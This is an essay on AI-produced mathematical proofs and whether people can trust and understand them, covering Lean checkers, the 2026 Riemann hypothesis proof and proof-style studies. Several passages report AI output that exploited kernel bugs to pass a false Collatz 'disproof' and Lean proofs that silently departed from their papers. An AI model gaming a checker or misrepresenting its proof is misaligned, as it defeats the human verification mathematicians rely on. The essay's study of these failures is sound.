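Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program did, and could in principle have said at any moment which configuration it was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent, and argue that only a transparent process can directly give us a priori knowledge.

They then imagine someone who trains a neural network to do the work of Appel and Haken's program, which they simplify to deciding whether a map needs more than four colours. The network makes no mistakes on test cases with known answers and then approves all the configurations. We would have strong evidence that it was right, but only the kind that any good track record provides. We couldn't say that the network had done our reasoning for us, because we wouldn't know what it had done. Burge says something similar about a genius, much like Tymoczko's Simon,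 whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow.

This doesn't matter if people can check the result themselves. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a language model to find a collection of 512 strings of eight digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2. Any three strings in the collection have at least one position where exactly two of them share a digit. The previous record was 496 strings. For any two strings, only one third string could break the rule, so a patient person could check the collection by going through its 130,816 pairs, without knowing how the model found it.

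Duede and Davey consider a case in which an opaque model writes a formal proof too long for anyone to check by hand, and we run a transparent checker on it. The checker is transparent because we could in principle describe each step it takes, such as "it is now checking step 15,435, which infers B from A and 'if A, then B'", just as Appel and Haken could for their program. If the checker finds no errors, we know a priori that the theorem is true, even though we understand neither the model nor the proof. Our knowledge comes from the checker, so it doesn't matter how strange the model is.

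This argument is convincing if the checker works. But in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean's kernel accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug.

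On Burge's account, we may trust a resource only as long as we have no reason to doubt it. A mathematician writing a proof in good faith would be very unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs, so it seems reasonable to trust the kernel by default when it accepts such a proof. But an AI system that tries anything the kernel might accept could well find them, and the Collatz case gives us a reason to look for evidence that it hasn't. That would include the software's history and the results of other checkers, the kind of evidence Tymoczko had in mind. So Duede and Davey seem right that a checker can give us knowledge of a theorem whose proof nobody understands, but it is less clear that this knowledge is always a priori.

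### What a check in Lean requires

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the Xena blog, proposed four questions in November 2026 for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a proof:

1. Does the formal statement say what the mathematicians meant?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

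He illustrates the first with a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all whole numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice this.

Other statements are much harder to check. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library, Mathlib, doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove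 it. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and presumably no one could prove it. But the theorem would still be true if a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, so the proof isn't evidence against that mistake.

Buzzard found that the main theorem was missing from the code for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which algebraists have been trying to settle since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so a reader would have to compare the paper with the code to find out.

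Answering the second question requires only a computer, though it may need to be a powerful one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question arises because Lean code can introduce its own definitions and notation, so a theorem may look like the intended one but mean something else. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a way to rule this out. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib's definitions, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched what the code proved. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which made the first question easy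 too.

To answer the fourth, the communities ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, on an exported copy of the proof. How much this helps is disputed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and points out that nanoda also accepted the false Collatz proof. De Moura answers that the false proof needed two different bugs, one of which nanoda's author had already fixed, so people should use current versions of both programs. Both points are fair. But even if Paulson is right about the record, independent checkers could still be useful, because proofs that exploit bugs may have been rare until now.

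In October 2026 Lean also began to include checkers that come with their own correctness proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the first, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it can't accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche isn't wholly independent of the program it is meant to back up. The proof also assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem makes an assumption of this kind unavoidable. Bugs could remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Lean also includes a translation of it into another language. Yu and Jia point out that all of this runs on operating systems and chips that mathematicians can't realistically audit, and that some Pentium processors sold in 1994 made mistakes in division.

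So the first question depends most on human judgement, because someone has to read the definitions and decide whether they express the intended idea. Computers can mostly answer the second and third. For the fourth, people also have to decide how many checkers are enough and which assumptions to accept. Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, and a good library of definitions makes it easier.

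Even when all four answers are yes, Lean has checked only the formal proof, not the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. An AI system trying to produce code that compiles can change the argument without saying so. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, as long as its formal statement is right. But anyone who studies the paper to find out why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked and that could contain mistakes.

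### What an oracle would leave out

Buzzard, who had been leading his own project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's version, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had already accepted Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, so they gained certainty but no new ideas. The four-colour theorem had left people similarly dissatisfied. More than twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", although he had helped find a simpler proof. Thurston thought the controversy over the use of a computer came more from this wish to understand than from doubt about the result.

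In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Logicians have shown that no such machine can exist, but Rav wanted to know what we would lose if one did. If we proved theorems only to find out whether they are true, we could stop proving them once we had such a machine. Rav thought this would be a disaster, because mathematicians develop most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. No one had proved it, but attempts to do so had produced techniques used throughout number theory.

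PYTHIAGORA could provide proofs as well as answers. We could ask how long a theorem's shortest formal proof is, then take the alphabetically first proof of that length and ask whether its first symbol is in the first half of the alphabet. If the alphabet has 64 symbols, halving it six times identifies each symbol, so about 60,000 questions would give us a proof with 10,000 symbols. We would still have to work out why the proof works. Enayat notes that current AI systems already go beyond Rav's machine by suggesting lemmas, analogies and alternative explanations, but he still expects certified proofs to become abundant while human understanding lags behind.

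In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) describes more precisely what would be missing. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed that even after checking that each step of a proof is correct, most people still want to know why the steps come in that order. Avigad thinks that understanding a piece of mathematics means being able to do certain things, such as justify the steps of a proof, see how someone could have found it and find similar proofs.

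His example is the theorem that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². One proof consists of a single equation:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

You can check it by multiplying out both sides, but you may have no idea where it came from.

The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi, and the norm of a + bi is the product of the two, a² + b². The two square roots of −1, i and −i, behave the same way in addition and multiplication, so the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. The norm of a product is therefore the product of the norms. The sums of two squares are exactly the norms, so the theorem follows.

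Someone who understands the second proof can use it to find other theorems. If we replace i with a square root of −2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4². Lean can check either proof, and its `ring` command proves the equation in the first one immediately. Checking makes us equally certain of both proofs, but a student who has seen only the first would find it harder to discover the theorem about a² + 2b².

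Avigad's account allows for partial understanding, which is probably the usual kind. Scholze once had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze compared Lean to an assistant that helped people find their way through a jungle. So a checker's feedback can help people gain some of the abilities Avigad describes.

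### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if someone could turn it into a formal proof, and they say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to do what mathematicians want proofs to do, which includes improving their understanding.

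They argue that correctness isn't sufficient, because a correct proof may establish something nobody cares about or be impossible for any mathematician to understand. They also argue that it isn't necessary, because mathematicians don't require proofs to fit any particular formal system. For example, logicians highly value Gentzen's 1936 proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, even though Gödel's second theorem implies that the proof can't be carried out within Peano arithmetic itself (assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent). Some arguments with serious mistakes are valuable too. Kempe's failed proof contained key ideas of the eventual proof, according to Quanta Magazine (2023).

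Weatherall and Wolfson admit that they can't give an example of a widely accepted proof that no formal system could express, and they doubt that anyone could. So their second claim is weaker than it sounds. Their first claim follows fairly directly from what they mean by epistemic value. Someone who thinks the purpose of a proof is to justify a theorem could agree that a good proof also does other things. Weatherall and Wolfson accept this, but they deny that formal proofs are what justify mathematicians' beliefs. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already found convincing, they say, so the formal version owes its authority to the informal one. This is plausible for Euclid's theorems, but less so for a theorem that has only a formal proof.

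De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and propose that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, so that experts can grasp its ideas and pass them on. They think proofs are special because proofs give us reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians trust each other all the time, but in principle each could check a proof alone. Lipton, by contrast, believed Appel and Haken while admitting that he had no first-hand knowledge that their proof was correct. One of his reasons was that he knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming.

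Duede seems to hold both that a checker can give us a priori knowledge of a theorem and that a proof has to be intelligible. These views are compatible if we can know a theorem without having what he and De Toffoli would call a proof. But their point about trust supports only part of their definition of proof, because a person with millions of years could check the 200-terabyte record without taking anyone's word and still not find it intelligible.

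The opposing view is that a checked formal proof is a full proof, and that explanation is valuable but not needed to establish a theorem. McCarthy's letter was an early version of this view, which agrees with the definition of formal proof that goes back to Hilbert. The Lean and Mathlib communities seem to hold it too. They certified that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, and said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

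Heegner's paper is a problem for anyone who makes intelligibility part of the definition of proof. Few mathematicians followed the paper in 1952, but mathematicians now say it was already essentially a proof. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that it was always intelligible, since people understood it when they went back to it. But then no one can yet say that a formal proof written by an AI system isn't a proof, because people may understand it later. If De Toffoli and Duede say instead that an argument becomes a proof only when people actually understand it, then Heegner hadn't proved his theorem when he published it.

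It therefore seems better to count a checked formal proof as a proof, even though it may lack much of what mathematicians want. A theorem can be very useful even if nobody understands its proof. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is never wrong by more than (√x ln x)/(8π), once x is at least 2,657. Anyone can now use this limit without assuming the hypothesis. But people who don't understand why the hypothesis is true can't adapt its proof to other problems.

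An AI system might understand a proof that no human does. Avigad deliberately describes the abilities that make up understanding without saying who or what must have them, and he mentions neural networks and whole communities as well as individual people. On his account, if a system can explain a proof, adapt it and use its ideas to prove other theorems, it understands the proof.

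## Are the proofs that AI writes beyond human understanding?

When Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could have read it through. Within two weeks, people working with AI systems had made it more than two hundred times shorter and explained part of it in ordinary mathematical language, though not its hardest step.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and there is one natural way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of these other zeros, all of which have real part 1/2, but there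 are infinitely many, so checking them one by one cannot prove the hypothesis.

Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. It also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of similar functions. There was no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge himself had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

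Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the program nanoda checked the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof the same day and a 265-page version the day after. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, and describes it as a work in progress in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

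On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein ran checks on the compact edition, and by the next day six kernels had accepted it. On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz released a paper with a short derivation that builds on both Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide.

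Here is a rough calculation of how long one person would need to read each version, at five seconds a line and eight hours a day. (The earlier figure of 16 years assumed ten seconds a line.)

| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 17 million | about 8 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 | about 7 weeks |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 | about 2 weeks |

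Nobody could follow Lean code at that speed. But even someone who needed a hundred times as long, or about eight minutes a line, could read the compact edition in less than four years, while the original would take about 800. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof isn't always easier to follow.

### What the explanations leave out

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to Alpöge's version, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that use well-understood methods. We can illustrate the easier steps with a sum over prime powers. Let Λ(n) be ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, so that Λ(2) and Λ(8) are both ln 2 and Λ(6) is 0. For any number y, add up Λ(n)(y/n − 1) for all n up to y. The total is close to y ln y − (1 + γ)y, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Call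 the difference G(y):

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y.

A classical formula expresses G(y) as the sum of ln 2π, one wave for each of the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis is about, and a correction that shrinks as y grows. The wave from a zero with real part β has a height proportional to yᵝ. If the hypothesis is true, the waves together can move G(y) away from ln 2π by at most about 0.046√y. For y = 10, this limit is about 0.146, and the actual difference is 0.023, since G(10) is 1.861 and ln 2π is 1.838.

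If some zero had real part 0.6, G(y) would eventually swing above and below ln 2π by roughly y⁰·⁶, which grows faster than √y. So we can rule out such a zero by proving that G(y) never rises that high over long enough stretches. An upper bound is enough because the swings would go in both directions. Ruling out all the zeros to the right of the line also rules out any to the left, because zeros off the line come in pairs. For example, a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6.

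Alpöge's proof applies this kind of reasoning to combinations of many such sums. A graduate student in number theory could probably learn it. The hard part is proving the upper bound, which the proof does with advanced tools that number theorists already had. One of them is the theta lift, which turns one highly symmetric function into another. The new part seems to be the number of theta lifts. To deal with primes up to x, the proof applies about √x of them one after another, a number that Claude suggested. For primes up to a trillion, that is about a million lifts.

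Rubinstein's guide deduces the hypothesis from three estimates, two of which it proves from published theorems. The third, an inequality called (M), is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. The guide reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of these outright, and it says which facts it takes from the Lean code.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) starts from a sum over inert primes, which remain prime in some larger number system. Among the numbers a + bi, for example, 3 is inert but 5 isn't, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Holtz shows that evaluating the sum at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on) is enough to detect any zero to the right of the line. The paper then restates the remaining estimate in a form that doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates, but it doesn't derive the bound for one part of the estimate,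 the "signed finite-place contribution".

Both accounts explain why the hypothesis follows from an estimate, but rely on Lean for at least part of that estimate. Lean has checked the whole proof, so only the explanations have gaps. These gaps aren't good evidence that people can't understand the rest, because Rubinstein posted his guide just two days after the proof came out, and Holtz's paper followed ten days later.

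People often need much longer than that for a human proof. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

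### Results that people could check quickly

Many other AI results are easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, like this one of order 4:

```
1   1   1   1
1  -1   1  -1
1   1  -1  -1
1  -1  -1   1
```

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Nobody had found one for twelve of the orders (numbers of rows) below 2,000 where one might exist. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists an announcement by Alpöge and others, assisted by Claude, of matrices for all twelve. The smallest has 668 rows, and to check it, a computer only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows.

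The Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions near each point. For this map, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere, and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes the map. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

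With the help of the model Claude Fable 5, Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map of degree 7 in three variables. Its Jacobian determinant is constant, but it sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. A student with an algebra program could confirm this by computing nine derivatives, expanding the determinant and substituting the two points. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" in July 2026 that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The title suggests that there was still something to understand after people had checked the counterexample.

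The invariant subspace problem is about lines and other subspaces that a linear map sends into themselves. For example, reflecting the plane in the line y = x leaves that line where it is. In any complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear map sends some line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar is always true of closed subspaces in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a map with no such subspace. According to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, the company's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed proof checkers. The few people with the training to read the paper can study all of it.

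In these three cases, the AI system found a single object with a surprising property. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros, so no single object could prove it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers surveyed AI results in August 2026 and found that they were mostly counterexamples. Gowers credited these results to wide knowledge and a willingness to explore paths that people would think unpromising. He proposed a harder test for future systems, which is to prove theorems by methods that seem surprising at first but natural afterwards.

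### Proving Euclid again

Famous results are a poor test of whether AI systems write proofs differently from people, because there may be no human proof to compare with the AI's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead had AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* for their paper *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a model received only the statement and the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions it was allowed to cite, and it had to list everything it used. The researchers compared these lists with the citations in Thomas Heath's English translation.

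They measured similarity by dividing the number of items two lists share by the number of different items in both lists combined. For example, Heath's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles cites three earlier propositions. If a model cited the same three, plus the definition of parallel lines and the rule that equals added to equals are equal, the similarity would be 3/5, or 0.6.

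The average similarity between two runs of Opus was about 0.68, and between a run of Opus and Heath it was about 0.37. About 40% of the AI models' citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Compared with Heath, the models also tended to cite earlier theorems that were further from the one they were proving. Their proofs averaged between 375 and 702 words, depending on the model, while Heath's averaged 314.

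The similarity figures are less striking than they look, because we would expect a model to resemble itself more than it resembles Euclid. But Li and colleagues also report that different models' citations were more like each other overall than like human ones. The figures for basic citations may partly reflect the instructions, since the models had to list everything they used, while the *Elements* includes many definitions that its proofs never explicitly cite. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the prompts, but a fairer comparison would be with people who also had to list everything they used.

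A second part of the study gives more evidence about whether the reasoning was unfamiliar. An AI judge classified the proofs, and human experts checked all those it marked as wrong and a sample of those it marked as taking a different route from Heath's. After the models had redone the faulty proofs, about 5% of Opus's proofs cited exactly what Heath does, 68% followed the same logical path in more or less detail, and 27% took a different route. The newer models made no errors, but Fable 5.1 took a different route for only 34 of the 465 propositions, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 161. So greater ability didn't consistently lead to less familiar proofs.

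Opus was more likely to take a different route when the human proof was long, doing so for 10% of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69% of those with the longest. Research papers are much longer than anything in Euclid, so AI proofs of new theorems might differ more from what a person would have written. But this pattern may not carry over, because the models had presumably seen proofs of Euclid's theorems in training, and a new theorem has no known proof to follow or depart from.

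### Unused shortcuts

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examines recent research-level proofs by comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. It also includes three smaller collections of AI proofs and two human research projects. Aryal compiled them all against the same version of Mathlib and measured their proof terms, the full derivations that Lean's kernel checks.

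An author who needs the same argument in several places can save repetition by proving it once as a lemma and then citing it. Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, while Mathlib's achieved 73%.

One possible explanation is that AI systems rely more on automatic routines like `simp`, which produce long derivations that nobody has tidied up. Aryal therefore looked separately at proofs that don't use these routines. The gap narrowed but remained, at 55% versus 86%.

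OpenAI's proofs also contain many unnecessary intermediate claims. A lemma normally shortens a proof, but 40% of the OpenAI proofs would get shorter if one removed their intermediate claims and put the reasoning directly where it is needed. For Mathlib the figure was 13%. A reader who assumes that each claim is there for a reason could waste a lot of time on such proofs.

Aryal also compared the kinds of steps the proofs use. The mix in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of it. After Aryal allowed for automatic routines, the ratio was still between 3.4 and 3.9. The comparison doesn't control for subject matter, so some of the difference may come from the area of mathematics rather than from whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

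Two of Aryal's first impressions turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's mostly because they call more automatic routines. They also seemed more compressible than Mathlib's, but were not when those routines were excluded.

Mathlib is a demanding standard because people write and revise it for others to reuse. A mathematician's first proof of a new theorem might also look untidy beside it. The measurements are good evidence that the AI proofs reuse their own work less than a well-edited library does, but they are no evidence that people couldn't learn the ideas in those proofs.

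### What happens after a proof

Tao gave a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians on what mathematicians want besides proofs. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes five stages that a result goes through. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result becomes part of the standard theory, which usually means finding "its right proof rather than its first proof" and connecting it to related results.

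AI systems have made the first two stages much faster. Tao expected this to cause "proof indigestion", with proofs piling up faster than people could explain or absorb them. Dozens of AI-written solutions were already waiting on a website devoted to Paul Erdős's problems, and in many cases no expert had volunteered to vouch for them. Tao also warned in August that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

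Torres reports that when Alpöge released his code, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them. A readable proof that the Euler equations of fluid flow can break down came first, followed by a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Alpöge's result on the Riemann hypothesis, which had only Lean code, came last.

Poor writing makes the third stage harder. Tao complains that AI-written papers spend too long on trivial points and rush or even obscure the most original ones. But he thinks a proof can also be too polished. When people write, they usually leave traces of the steps they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers can see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by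 struggling through such papers, and later he looked forward to reading them.

Clearer writing may sometimes be easy to get. In October 2026 the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted someone who said that most of OpenAI's new papers were hard to read, even for experts. According to this person, a colleague had asked Claude for a clearer version of one paper and got it. The person wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

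The last stage may be the hardest to speed up. In the spring of 2026, the mathematician David Bessis predicted in *The fall of the theorem economy* that formal mathematics would split into an intelligible layer like Mathlib and a layer he calls "Mathslop", a library of theorems whose proofs no human has ever understood. His example was a 200,000-line AI-written formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. People already understood her proofs, but the code had no clear definitions or general lemmas that other projects could use.

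Bessis learned from his own research how much definitions matter. One of his best theorems was fairly easy to prove once he had found the right concepts. The hard part was realising that such a theorem should exist. He thinks mathematicians used to get new concepts and new theorems together, because people could rarely solve a famous problem without inventing a concept. AI systems may be able to provide the theorems without the concepts.

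Bessis also imagined that within a year an AI lab might spend billions of dollars and produce a 2,000,000-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he didn't expect exactly this to happen. Alpöge's version was more than eight times as long as that imagined proof, but Sernau's compact edition is less than a twentieth as long. Sernau's edition would still belong in Bessis's second layer until somebody understood it. Bessis accepts that AI systems may eventually get better than people at finding good concepts too, although he thought they had barely begun to do so.

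### Proofs that would take more than a lifetime

Gamburd made a darker prediction in September 2026, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. He expects proofs so strange, long and tangled that no one could understand them in a lifetime. He arranges proofs on a staircase, with the ones people have followed least at the top. The proof of the four-colour theorem is on one of the lower steps, because people designed its strategy. Higher up is a proof about fluid flow that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster found with AI assistance. Buckmaster could still explain its main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. OpenAI's 166-page paper, which nobody was known to have read in full, is one step above that, and the proofs Gamburd predicts are higher still.

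His reason is that developers train AI systems to produce proofs that a checker accepts, and the checker doesn't test whether people can read them. This explains why a first proof might be unreadable, but it doesn't show that every proof of the theorem must be. Once a system has a proof, its developers can ask it for a shorter or clearer one, as Sernau and his colleagues did. Alpöge's version, at eight minutes a line, would have fitted Gamburd's description, and it was the only version for five days.

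Some theorems have no short proof from a given set of axioms, but logicians have mostly shown this for statements they built for the purpose. If a famous theorem had only a very long proof, we would probably find out by trying and failing for years to shorten it.

### Foreign concepts or familiar difficulties?

An AI proof might be hard to understand because it is long, because it is badly written, or because it relies on a concept that people can't learn. The Riemann hypothesis case suggests that a proof might also be hard because it uses more areas of mathematics than any one person knows. Torres mentions the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Some specialists would know each part, but few people could follow how all the parts fit together, even though people invented every concept in the proof.

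Length clearly made Alpöge's original version harder to understand, and Sernau's rewrite cut that length by more than 99%. Aryal and Tao criticise AI proofs for poor organisation and explanation, which editing can improve. Li and colleagues found that most of the AI proofs of Euclid's theorems use an approach that people already knew.

There is much less evidence for foreign concepts. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on one, people might have trouble even saying what the hard part claims, but Rubinstein could state all thirteen missing hypotheses in classical terms. The chain of √x theta lifts is surprising, but an expert who knows what a theta lift is can understand applying many of them in a row. It is more like AlphaProof's choice of ab + 1, an idea that people could learn but might not have thought of. A few weeks of work can't rule out a harder idea in the part of the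 estimate that nobody has yet explained on paper.

AI systems learned mathematics from people, so it would be surprising if their first proofs used very different concepts. Gamburd describes a test, proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, of what a system could do without human mathematics. The system would be given no human data or theory and asked whether a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan's about the sizes of certain whole numbers is true. Mathematicians proved this conjecture in the 1970s using large theories that they had built for other reasons. Sarnak expects the system to fail on this conjecture and on most theorems whose known proofs depend on such theories. To succeed, it would have to replace those theories with something of its own or do without them.

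Even then, we might not learn from the proof which concepts the system used to find it. A person can discover a theorem by picturing a shape and then publish only algebra. Similarly, an AI system that writes in Lean has to express its argument using Mathlib's definitions, or new ones built from them, however it found the proof.

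## Do AI systems use concepts people lack, and can people learn them?

Researchers can find out which concepts an AI system uses by examining its internal computations as well as its output. The most direct attempt to find new concepts this way and teach them to people is in chess, where machines have been stronger than people for decades.

### What counts as a concept in a network

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, often treat a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. Suppose one layer of a chess network has only three numbers, and the second minus the third is high whenever White's king is in danger. The direction (0, 1, −1) then detects danger. Activations of (4, 5, 1) score 5 − 1 = 4 on it, and activations of (4, 2, 3)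 score 2 − 3 = −1. Real layers can have thousands of numbers. To check that the network uses a direction, researchers can, for example, change the activations along it and see whether the chosen move changes.

Some definitions of "concept" are much broader. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) treats any property defined by some function of the machine as a concept. Examples include "the machine refuses to answer" and "neuron 1383 fires".

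Finding a concept in a network doesn't show that people lack it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. An unnamed direction in those activations might represent a familiar idea, a mixture of several, or a pattern specific to one chess position.

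### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and using its network to judge them. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They searched for a direction that scored higher at every step of the continuation AlphaZero chose than in worse ones it had considered. If the plan was to avoid something, the score had to be lower instead. They favoured directions that used few of the layer's numbers, to leave out irrelevant information.

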